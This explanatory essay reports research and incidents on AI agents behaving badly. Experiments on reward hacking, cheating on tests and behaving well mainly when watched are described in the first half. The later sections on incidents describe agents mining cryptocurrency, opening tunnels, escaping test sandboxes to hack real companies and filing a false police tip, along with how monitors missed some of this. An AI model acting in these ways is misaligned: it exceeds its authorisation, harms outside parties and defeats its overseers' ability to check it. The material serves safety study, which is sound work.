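In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Ömer Veysel Çağatan and Xuandong Zhao gave four language models a text drawing of each grid and told them the agent's symbol and the four possible moves, without explaining the goal, the rewards or the dangers. In Island Navigation, the earlier learners had stepped into the water more than 100 times in training. All four language models averaged close to the best possible score there with no training on the task, because they could use knowledge from text instead of learning from those failures.

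The models applied the same knowledge less reliably elsewhere. All four had negative average scores in the lava grid. One model walked around the lava in one episode but moved up into it in another because it had misjudged which column it was in. Good scores could also be accidental. In a grid with an off switch, one model scored well on safety because it let the switch stop it, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the switch for an object to pick up.

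For the training experiments, Çağatan and Zhao used smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which initially scored very poorly on all four grids they chose. GRPO, with groups of four, worked well on the lava grid but mostly failed on the other three.

On the island, most of the models learned to walk into the water. They seem to have treated it like the goal, since both end the episode. An agent loses 1 point per step, so one that drowns on its third step loses about 3 points, while one that wanders for all 50 loses 50. In a group with one quick drowning and three long walks, the drowning has an advantage of about +1.7, so training reinforces it. However, one of three runs with the largest model found the goal and reached a nearly perfect score.

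In Boat Race, the models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow instead of going around the track. In Absent Supervisor, they took the forbidden shortcut. Çağatan and Zhao attribute these results to a failure to explore. In their view, the models understand the grid well enough to head immediately for the nearest reward, and training makes this behavior persist before they have tried the safe route.

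They tried several remedies:

- A prompt that told the model to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move made it explore more at first, but it settled on the shortcut once it had found it.
- A longer record of its own recent moves made no difference.
- A method that assigned credit to single steps rather than whole episodes gave the same results.
- An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its choices varied, had no useful effect at a low setting and made the output incoherent at a high one.

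The entropy bonus may fail because it varies single words, while a detour needs several unusual moves in a row. If a detour takes six such moves and the model has a 10% chance of making each one, it completes the detour once in a million attempts on average.

The explanation fits the island well, because the safe route there earns far more than drowning. It fits the other two grids less well. In Boat Race, an untrained model that completed laps averaged 24 visible points, only slightly more than the roughly 22 that trained models earned by stepping back and forth, so even an agent that had explored everything would have little reason to do laps. In Absent Supervisor, as with the 2017 learners, more exploration would not remove the incentive to take the shortcut when the supervisor is absent.

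The largest model's scores in Absent Supervisor support this reading. An agent that always takes the shortcut averages 32 visible points, because it is penalised in the half of episodes that have a supervisor. The largest model reached about 40, so it must often have avoided the forbidden tile when the supervisor was present. Its hidden score was only about 25, compared with 41 for an agent that always takes the safe route. It had apparently learned to behave well mainly when watched, which is the behaviour the reward encourages.

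### When cheating pays

The effects of a rewarded or imitated shortcut can spread in language models, whereas a rewarded shortcut in these grids stayed in its own grid. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor et al., 2025) is a dataset of harmless tasks whose instructions reveal a flaw in the grading. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) gives the example of a thank-you note scored by how often it uses phrases like "grateful". A model can cheat harmlessly by filling the note with these phrases.

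Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on such cheating answers and then asked it unrelated questions. The model had become more likely to give harmful answers. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to other kinds that were not in the training data. Training on similar answers without the cheating didn't have this effect.

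Bad behavior can also spread from training answers that are not themselves bad. Tan and colleagues found this with a dataset of strange tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model infers ill intent from the answers and moves away from its usual role as a helpful assistant.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, rewarded a model for its own cheating, whereas in the experiments above the model imitated cheating that somebody else had written. They gave a 70-billion-parameter model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, by the end it cheated almost every time.

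In those runs, the model also behaved worse in other situations. For example, Jose and Stastny tested whether it would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, or frame a colleague to gain more influence. Its average misbehaviour score rose as it learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. This is stronger evidence than the imitation studies provide that rewarding cheating can itself cause misbehaviour to spread to other situations, though it comes from a single model and one set of tasks.

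Teaching a model good rules first may not prevent it from learning harmful behaviour later. Khursheed and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model to follow a written list of rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests written as maths problems. After 60 steps of this second training, it gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the same model without the earlier rule training. By 120 steps the difference had almost disappeared.

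The rules did change how the model reasoned about its harmful answers. In 92% of them, it first argued that its rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". Without the earlier rule training, it did this in 34%. In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded cheating on programming tasks, and the rule-trained models learned to cheat too. They still cheated less than the ordinary model on the School of Reward Hacks tasks, which are quite unlike programming, so some effect of the earlier training remained.

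### Asking for the bad behaviour

When a training reward favours cheating and is too hard to fix, developers can change the model's instructions instead. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is wanted, then drop the instruction when training ends. The model still produces or imitates the behaviour in training, but it becomes less likely to do so later without being asked.

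Tan and colleagues illustrate the idea with maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers normally learns to use both Spanish and capitals. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to each training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English, often in capitals.

The proposed mechanism is that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising. Fine-tuning on examples reduces −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example answer. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. The choice of language then contributes about 4.6 to −ln p without the instruction but only 0.05 with it. With the instruction, making the model more likely to answer in Spanish in general can barely reduce −ln p further, while making it more likely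 to write in capitals can still reduce it a lot.

Two of their tests support this. In one, a placebo instruction with similar wording that didn't mention the bad behaviour failed to prevent the spread. In the other, they taught a model that someone named Bob speaks Spanish, and an instruction that relied on this fact worked only after the model had learned it.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried the method in four settings, in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. In one setting, every training answer was a program that passed the visible test but did not solve the problem. With two of the four instructions tested, the model wrote more correct programs after this training than before it. In most cases, the more strongly an instruction drew out the bad behaviour before training, the better it prevented that behaviour afterwards, with correlations from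 0.57 to 0.90.

The method can be sensitive to small changes in wording. In a test of whether a model agrees with a user's wrong answers, Wichers and colleagues found that an instruction to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked well, but that changing "behave" to "respond" made it much less effective.

Evidence from training with rewards is mixed but mostly favourable. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models told that cheating was acceptable still learned to cheat, but misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that never learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that telling models this reduced the spread of misbehaviour by 75 to 90% in realistic training, and Anthropic has since used the method to train its Claude models. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in an outside replication.

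Jose and Stastny also tested whether reading could have the same effect. They trained the model on about 56,000 made-up documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of cheating, even when challenged. But when they then rewarded it for cheating, it misbehaved more than models that had not read the documents, with misbehaviour scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. They think the documents were too weak to break a link between cheating and bad character that the model had learned in pretraining. A model's statements about a behaviour are therefore a poor guide to what it will learn from being rewarded for it.

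### Misbehaviour that waits for a trigger

A model can also seem fixed when it still misbehaves on certain prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment and reported in *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026) that each can leave misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data.

The first remedy is to dilute bad examples with good ones. The researchers trained GPT-4o on harmless conversations mixed with programs that contained hidden security flaws. Even when 90% of the mix was flawed code, the model gave harmful answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the researchers asked for answers in the form of Python code, the rate was 25%. It was still 22% when only 20% of the mix was flawed code.

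Training on good examples afterwards did better. After 10,000 harmless conversations, the model gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions, and about 0.4% of its answers were harmful when the questions included a request for code. These were concentrated in two of the eight questions.

Inoculation prompting had the most striking failure. The researchers used a dataset that teaches a model to answer as Hitler when a question has a particular format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in that format. After inoculation with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, most of the resulting models rarely or never gave that name without the instruction, but they gave it nearly every time with the instruction. An instruction *never* to adopt an unexpected character could also bring the persona back. With a differently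 worded inoculation, the persona returned only for instructions very close to the inoculation itself.

These experiments used imitation rather than rewards, which may make the method look worse than it is in practice. When GPT-4.1 trained on lies it had written itself, the original instruction triggered harmful answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the lies. Training a different model on written reasoning as well as answers reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Both changes bring the experiment closer to on-policy training with rewards, but Dubiński and colleagues didn't test that directly.

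Triggers like these make the sampling problem worse. If a bad answer appears only when a prompt asks for code, on-policy training on ordinary conversations will almost never sample it, however many groups it uses. A tester who doesn't know what the bad training data looked like is also unlikely to guess the trigger. The remedies are still worth using because they reduce how often a model misbehaves, but finding no bad answers on standard questions is weak evidence that the behaviour has gone.

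### Earlier unsafe actions in the record

Bad behaviour can also affect a model without any training, through a log of earlier actions. A language model working as an agent usually receives such a log before it chooses its next action. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, May 2026) tested whether unsafe actions in the log lead to more unsafe actions.

He wrote 100 short scenarios in fields such as medicine, finance and research. Each begins with three harmful actions that the agent has supposedly taken, then offers two safe options and two unsafe ones. In one scenario, a student has been discarding inconvenient survey answers, and the adviser asks for the raw data. One unsafe option is to backdate a document so that the deletions look planned.

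With a neutral instruction, four leading models of the time (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) never chose an unsafe option. Adding one sentence that told them to stay consistent with the strategy in the log made them choose one in 91 to 98% of scenarios. The sentence had little effect when the earlier actions were safe, and all 17 models tested then made unsafe choices at most 8% of the time.

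Models differed in how much unsafe history it took before they chose unsafe actions themselves. With the added sentence, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose unsafely 4% of the time after three safe actions and 100% of the time when one of the three was unsafe. GPT-5.5 stayed at 3% or below with one unsafe action and reached 76% with two. Smaller models from the same companies were often less affected. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose an unsafe option in only 14% of the main scenarios, perhaps because it is worse at continuing a pattern.

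The added sentence makes the result less alarming than the percentages suggest, since it is practically an instruction to continue. A bad record alone was not enough to make the four leading models choose unsafe options. Other models chose them even with the neutral instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 76% of scenarios, though changing the order of the options reduced this to 47%. One person wrote and scored all the scenarios, and the models named actions but did not carry them out.

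For an agent that learns by trial and error, this means that one harmful trial may make another more likely even if the agent's weights never change. Clearing the log after each mistake would prevent this. But the models that learned from danger warnings relied on a record of their mistakes, so clearing the log would also erase what a similar agent had learned.

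## Incidents in which AI agents acted harmfully during training and testing

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided beforehand what would count as harm and how to record it. In 2025 and 2026, several developers found that their agents had done harm that nobody had planned for. Their accounts, like medical case reports, describe a few events in detail because somebody noticed them.

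### Alarms from a firewall

A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained ROME, a language model agent for programming and similar work. In each training episode, ROME receives a task, runs commands in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and gets a reward at the end. According to the team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), the sandboxes restrict network access and keep a failure in one task from affecting the others.

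Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team had seen no sign of trouble in the training curves before this alarm.

The team took the suspicious traffic for an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured network control or an intruder. But the alerts kept returning, at irregular times and in several training runs. When the team compared the times of the alerts with the training records, they found that the traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was running code. They then saw in the logs of those episodes that the agent itself had started the commands that produced the traffic.

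The agent had opened a tunnel, a connection to an outside computer that could let someone in past the usual checks. It had also diverted processors meant for training to mining cryptocurrency. The task prompts contained no instructions to do either, and the tasks didn't require it. The traffic kept matching the agent's episodes, which is good evidence that the agent was responsible, since an intruder would have had no reason to time it that way.

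This kind of behaviour is hard to spot in training curves. Suppose an agent mines cryptocurrency in 10 of a million episodes. Even if those 10 episodes earned no reward instead of full marks, the average reward would fall by only 0.001%. If the agent also finishes its task while mining, the reward may not fall at all.

The team reviewed the logs of the whole dataset and sorted the problems into three groups: harmful actions, breaches of limits that people had set, and conduct that people can't check or trust. They then added dangers to otherwise ordinary tasks. One such task might push the agent towards changing protected system files to finish quickly. For each task, they produced an example run that avoided the danger and used it in later training. In their account of the incident, they don't report whether the alerts then stopped.

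### Whether ROME was exploring

Probing a network yields information about it, so ROME's probing could count as exploration. Mining is harder to count as exploration, because the agent learns nothing useful about a programming task from it. The agent might have been finding out what it could do with the machine, but the team published none of the agent's written reasoning. An action can also be exploration and still do harm, as with the bare wire.

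The behaviour may have begun by chance, since a language model picks its words with some randomness and long training gives rare behaviour many opportunities to occur. But random choices would hardly ever produce the several commands that must fit together to make a working tunnel, so the agent presumably knew those commands from pretraining.

Reward may have reinforced the mining afterwards. If the reward depends only on whether the finished program passes its tests, an episode that includes mining can still earn the full reward, and training may then make every step in it more likely, including the mining. Nobody has shown that this happened to ROME. The team doesn't report how many such episodes there were or what rewards they earned, so it is unclear whether the behaviour became more common.

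The team calls the events "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" normally describes a step towards some goal, but the team says these steps didn't serve the task and doesn't identify another goal. Giving the same tasks to the model from before that training, to see whether it mined less often, could show that reinforcement learning was the cause, but the team reports no such comparison. It also doesn't discuss whether anything in the task files suggested mining, or provide full logs. The account establishes that an agent did these things unasked during training, but not why.

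### Tests that reached the real internet

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 of its own test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A fourth incident was found in August, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed.

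All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a practice target and retrieve secret information. The models had internet access, although their instructions said they didn't. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to target. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

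Anthropic described the cases more fully in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in PyPI, the public library from which most users of the programming language Python install their software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used access details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
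- An internal research model lost its practice target when the test environment shut it down after 24 hours. The model looked for it elsewhere and broke into a system belonging to an unrelated third party.
- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the secret, came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and attacked it. The model downloaded user data and deleted a user's account.
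- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. After that it broke into a third party's machine.

In August 2026, CNN reported that Meta had confirmed a similar case (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google had also confirmed one (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

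These were tests, so the models' weights were not changing. If a model was exploring, it was doing so within an episode to find the secret. No later version learned from the result unless someone trained it on the transcript.

### From honest mistake to recklessness

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had kept writing that the internet was simulated, and they appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed this. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and judged that the models had shown biased reasoning, which means reading the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness, which means being willing to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model said.

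The investigators showed each result that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, on its own, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised a sign that the systems were real in only 1% of its actions.

The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the copies had not read the instruction that there was no internet. Anyone who trusts that instruction should need more evidence to reject it. Suppose the model starts 99% sure that the internet is simulated, and each sign it meets is ten times as likely if the internet is real. If the signs are independent, the probability that the internet is real rises to about 9% after the first, 50% after the second and 91% after the third. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions and met many signs, so the false instruction can excuse it for misreading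 the first few, but not all of them.

Replays of the incident provide a stronger argument that Mythos 5 was reckless. Investigators restarted from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the attack had been an innocent mistake, the model should have acted outside the exercise less often once it recognised that the target might be real.

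The model avoided its original route to PyPI only when it was told unmistakably that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

The investigators also interrupted the transcript to ask whether the model's actions might affect anyone. Shortly after committing to the plan, the model admitted this possibility in up to 88% of its answers, but by the time it published the package, it almost never did. When it admitted some chance of harm, they asked why it was continuing. It took the admission back in 56% of these cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it gave a 5% probability that its target was real, then lowered this to 1 or 2% when asked why it was going ahead.

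Mythos 5's own earlier actions seem to have made it more likely to continue, as unsafe logs did in Rodríguez Salgado's scenarios. A reminder to leave other systems alone stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder.

The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, decided it was a complete replica, and later stopped attacking when it recognised a real company's name. In replays from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop is weak evidence of good judgement. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 32% chance of still attacking after 200. Anthropic points out that the chances may not be independent, in which case a model that doesn't stop early might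 never stop.

Investigators also replayed the point at which this model discovered that its target was gone, this time giving it a working way to abandon the task without penalty. It gave up every time within four turns. Liaw and Plaut's learner had a similar option, and the lack of one in the original run seems to have contributed to the harm.

Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real but assumed it had permission because it could reach the company from the exercise network. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years made no difference. A notice prohibiting access reduced the share of replays in which the model engaged with the company from about 69% to 23%, and in most of the remaining cases it only read information. An explicit message from the operator reduced the share to zero. The same clue can therefore stop one model but have no effect on another, depending on what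 each has misunderstood.

Anthropic acknowledges that these replays have limits. Another model often supplied the results of actions, and language models did much of the scoring. Harmful actions already in the transcript may have made further ones more likely. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, although its second assessment was harsher than its first. It gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, broad access for an independent investigation.

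Anthropic had already announced changes at the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). New monitors halt a training or test run if a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Outside partners must meet set requirements before running unreleased models without the usual safeguards. After the September assessment, pre-release tests also included a faulty exercise with no permitted solution, which the company had never tried before.

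### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that, on live websites, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, obtained data meant to require a fee or an access token, and worked around the limits of its page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the hacking incidents.

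In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18 it came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about one. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on October 7. They found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to investigators.

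Anthropic classified most of the October cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task, instead of stopping. The police tip doesn't fit this description well. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a restriction blocked Haiku, and filling in a form is a natural way to try out a web page. The mistake seems to lie at least as much in the set-up as in the model, because the people who set the task let the model act on live pages without ruling out those where a made-up entry could do harm.

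Sizov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that the cases emerged from a review that began in July. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it was confident that it could control its agents, and it was also changing its training. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports the cutoff. Cutting off access removes the danger to outsiders, as a reset does on the cliff grid, but the tests no longer show how a model behaves on the real internet.

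### Five signals compared

Investigators in these cases distinguished harmless exploration from harm by asking whether the task needed the action, whether anyone had authorised it, whether the surroundings were visibly real, whether the agent hid what it was doing, and what damage resulted.

| Case | Needed for the task | Authorised | Signs of reality | Concealment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
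| ROME | No | No | Not reported | Not reported | Tunnel opened, processors diverted |
| Mythos 5 | Perhaps | No | Many, explained away | None found | Package on 15 machines, one database entered |
| Research model | No, its target was gone | No | Mostly pointed to real | None found | One outside system entered |
| Opus 4.7 | No | No, but assumed | Recognised | None found | Data copied, account deleted |
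| Police tip | Arguably | No | A live website | Not reported | Marked as spam |

Asking whether the task required the action settles the ROME case, because fixing a program does not require mining cryptocurrency. The question is less helpful for Mythos 5. According to a document in the exercise, one of the fictional users would regularly install a package that did not yet exist, so publishing a package under that name may have been the intended solution. Doing so would have been correct in a closed network, but on the open internet it was an attack.

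An observer reading the log could have had the same difficulty as the model, because the people running the test also thought the internet was closed. As with the cart on a wet floor, the log was missing an important fact, in this case that the internet was open. Checking where the traffic was going would have shown this regardless of what anyone believed, and the same kind of evidence exposed ROME.

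An observer who relies on the agent's explanations may also adopt its errors. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when the transcript included the model's reasoning, and about half when the investigators removed that reasoning.

Investigators found no concealment in the four hacking cases, so a detector that looked only for deceit would have missed them all. The lack of concealment does count in the models' favour on motive, because it fits a model that was pursuing its assigned task and had no wider plan. But it did not reduce the harm to the security company whose database Mythos 5 entered.

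The effect is the least useful warning signal because it comes last, and it can also be a misleading measure of the danger. Anthropic thinks that all 15 machines that installed the malicious package belonged to security firms, which install new packages in isolation to check them. PyPI removed the package within an hour. If ordinary users had installed it first, the same action could have done much more damage. The nuclear regulator scores events by what could have followed, and by that method this incident would rate as much more serious than its actual result.

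Authorisation seems the most useful of the five for preventing harm. An operator can specify it beforehand, and an observer can check it without knowing what the agent believes or how things will turn out. It also works when the agent is right about the facts, as Opus 4.7 was. But it requires someone to write down what is allowed, which nobody had done in the four hacking exercises.

### How often, and how many unnoticed

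The number of incidents is a poor measure of how often such behaviour occurs. Three of Anthropic's four incidents involved six runs out of about 141,000, or roughly 1 in 23,500. In another test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, which is nearly 5,000 times the other rate.

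Both figures are right, but they measure different things. The first covers many models and exercises, most of which presumably gave the model no reason to go beyond its target, and it counts only break-ins. The second covers one model in one set of runs and counts a wider range of actions. Because that test had only 43 runs, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Neither figure can be used to predict how an agent will behave in ordinary use.

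Some incidents may also have gone undetected. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but a method that catches only 40% of such cases could also find all four. The known incidents may also be easier to find than others, since earlier searches had already found them. In ROME's case, the firewall could detect only activity that crossed the network.

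### Whether the behaviour was a stage of learning

To show that bad behaviour was a necessary stage, researchers would have to compare the agent with one that learned the same skills without behaving badly. The ROME team had no such agent. Anthropic came closer to this comparison when it looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

During training, Mythos 5 showed mild forms of arguing its way past constraints it had recognised. A classifier found this in 3.4% of training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late in the process. On certain website tasks, the model also excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that the site was only simulated, which was true. This fell from about 0.65% to 0.14% over training. In some of these tasks, faults had made the proper solution unavailable, so the model tried improper ones, such as guessing passwords. The decline suggests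 that training did not consistently reward the habit. It doesn't show that the model had to behave badly to learn to behave well, because a habit can fade without having taught the model anything.

Anthropic built some training tasks that were deliberately impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left these tasks out of the final Mythos 5's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. Researchers later took a version from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it on a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the midway version averaged about 5.2, the final Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with the extra tasks about 2.8.

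So at least some of the bad reasoning in Mythos 5 was avoidable, and greater ability doesn't seem to require it. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while its more capable successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%. In tasks that a model could finish only by getting out of its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. All of these results come from simulations, though, and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when it had correctly said that its surroundings were fake.
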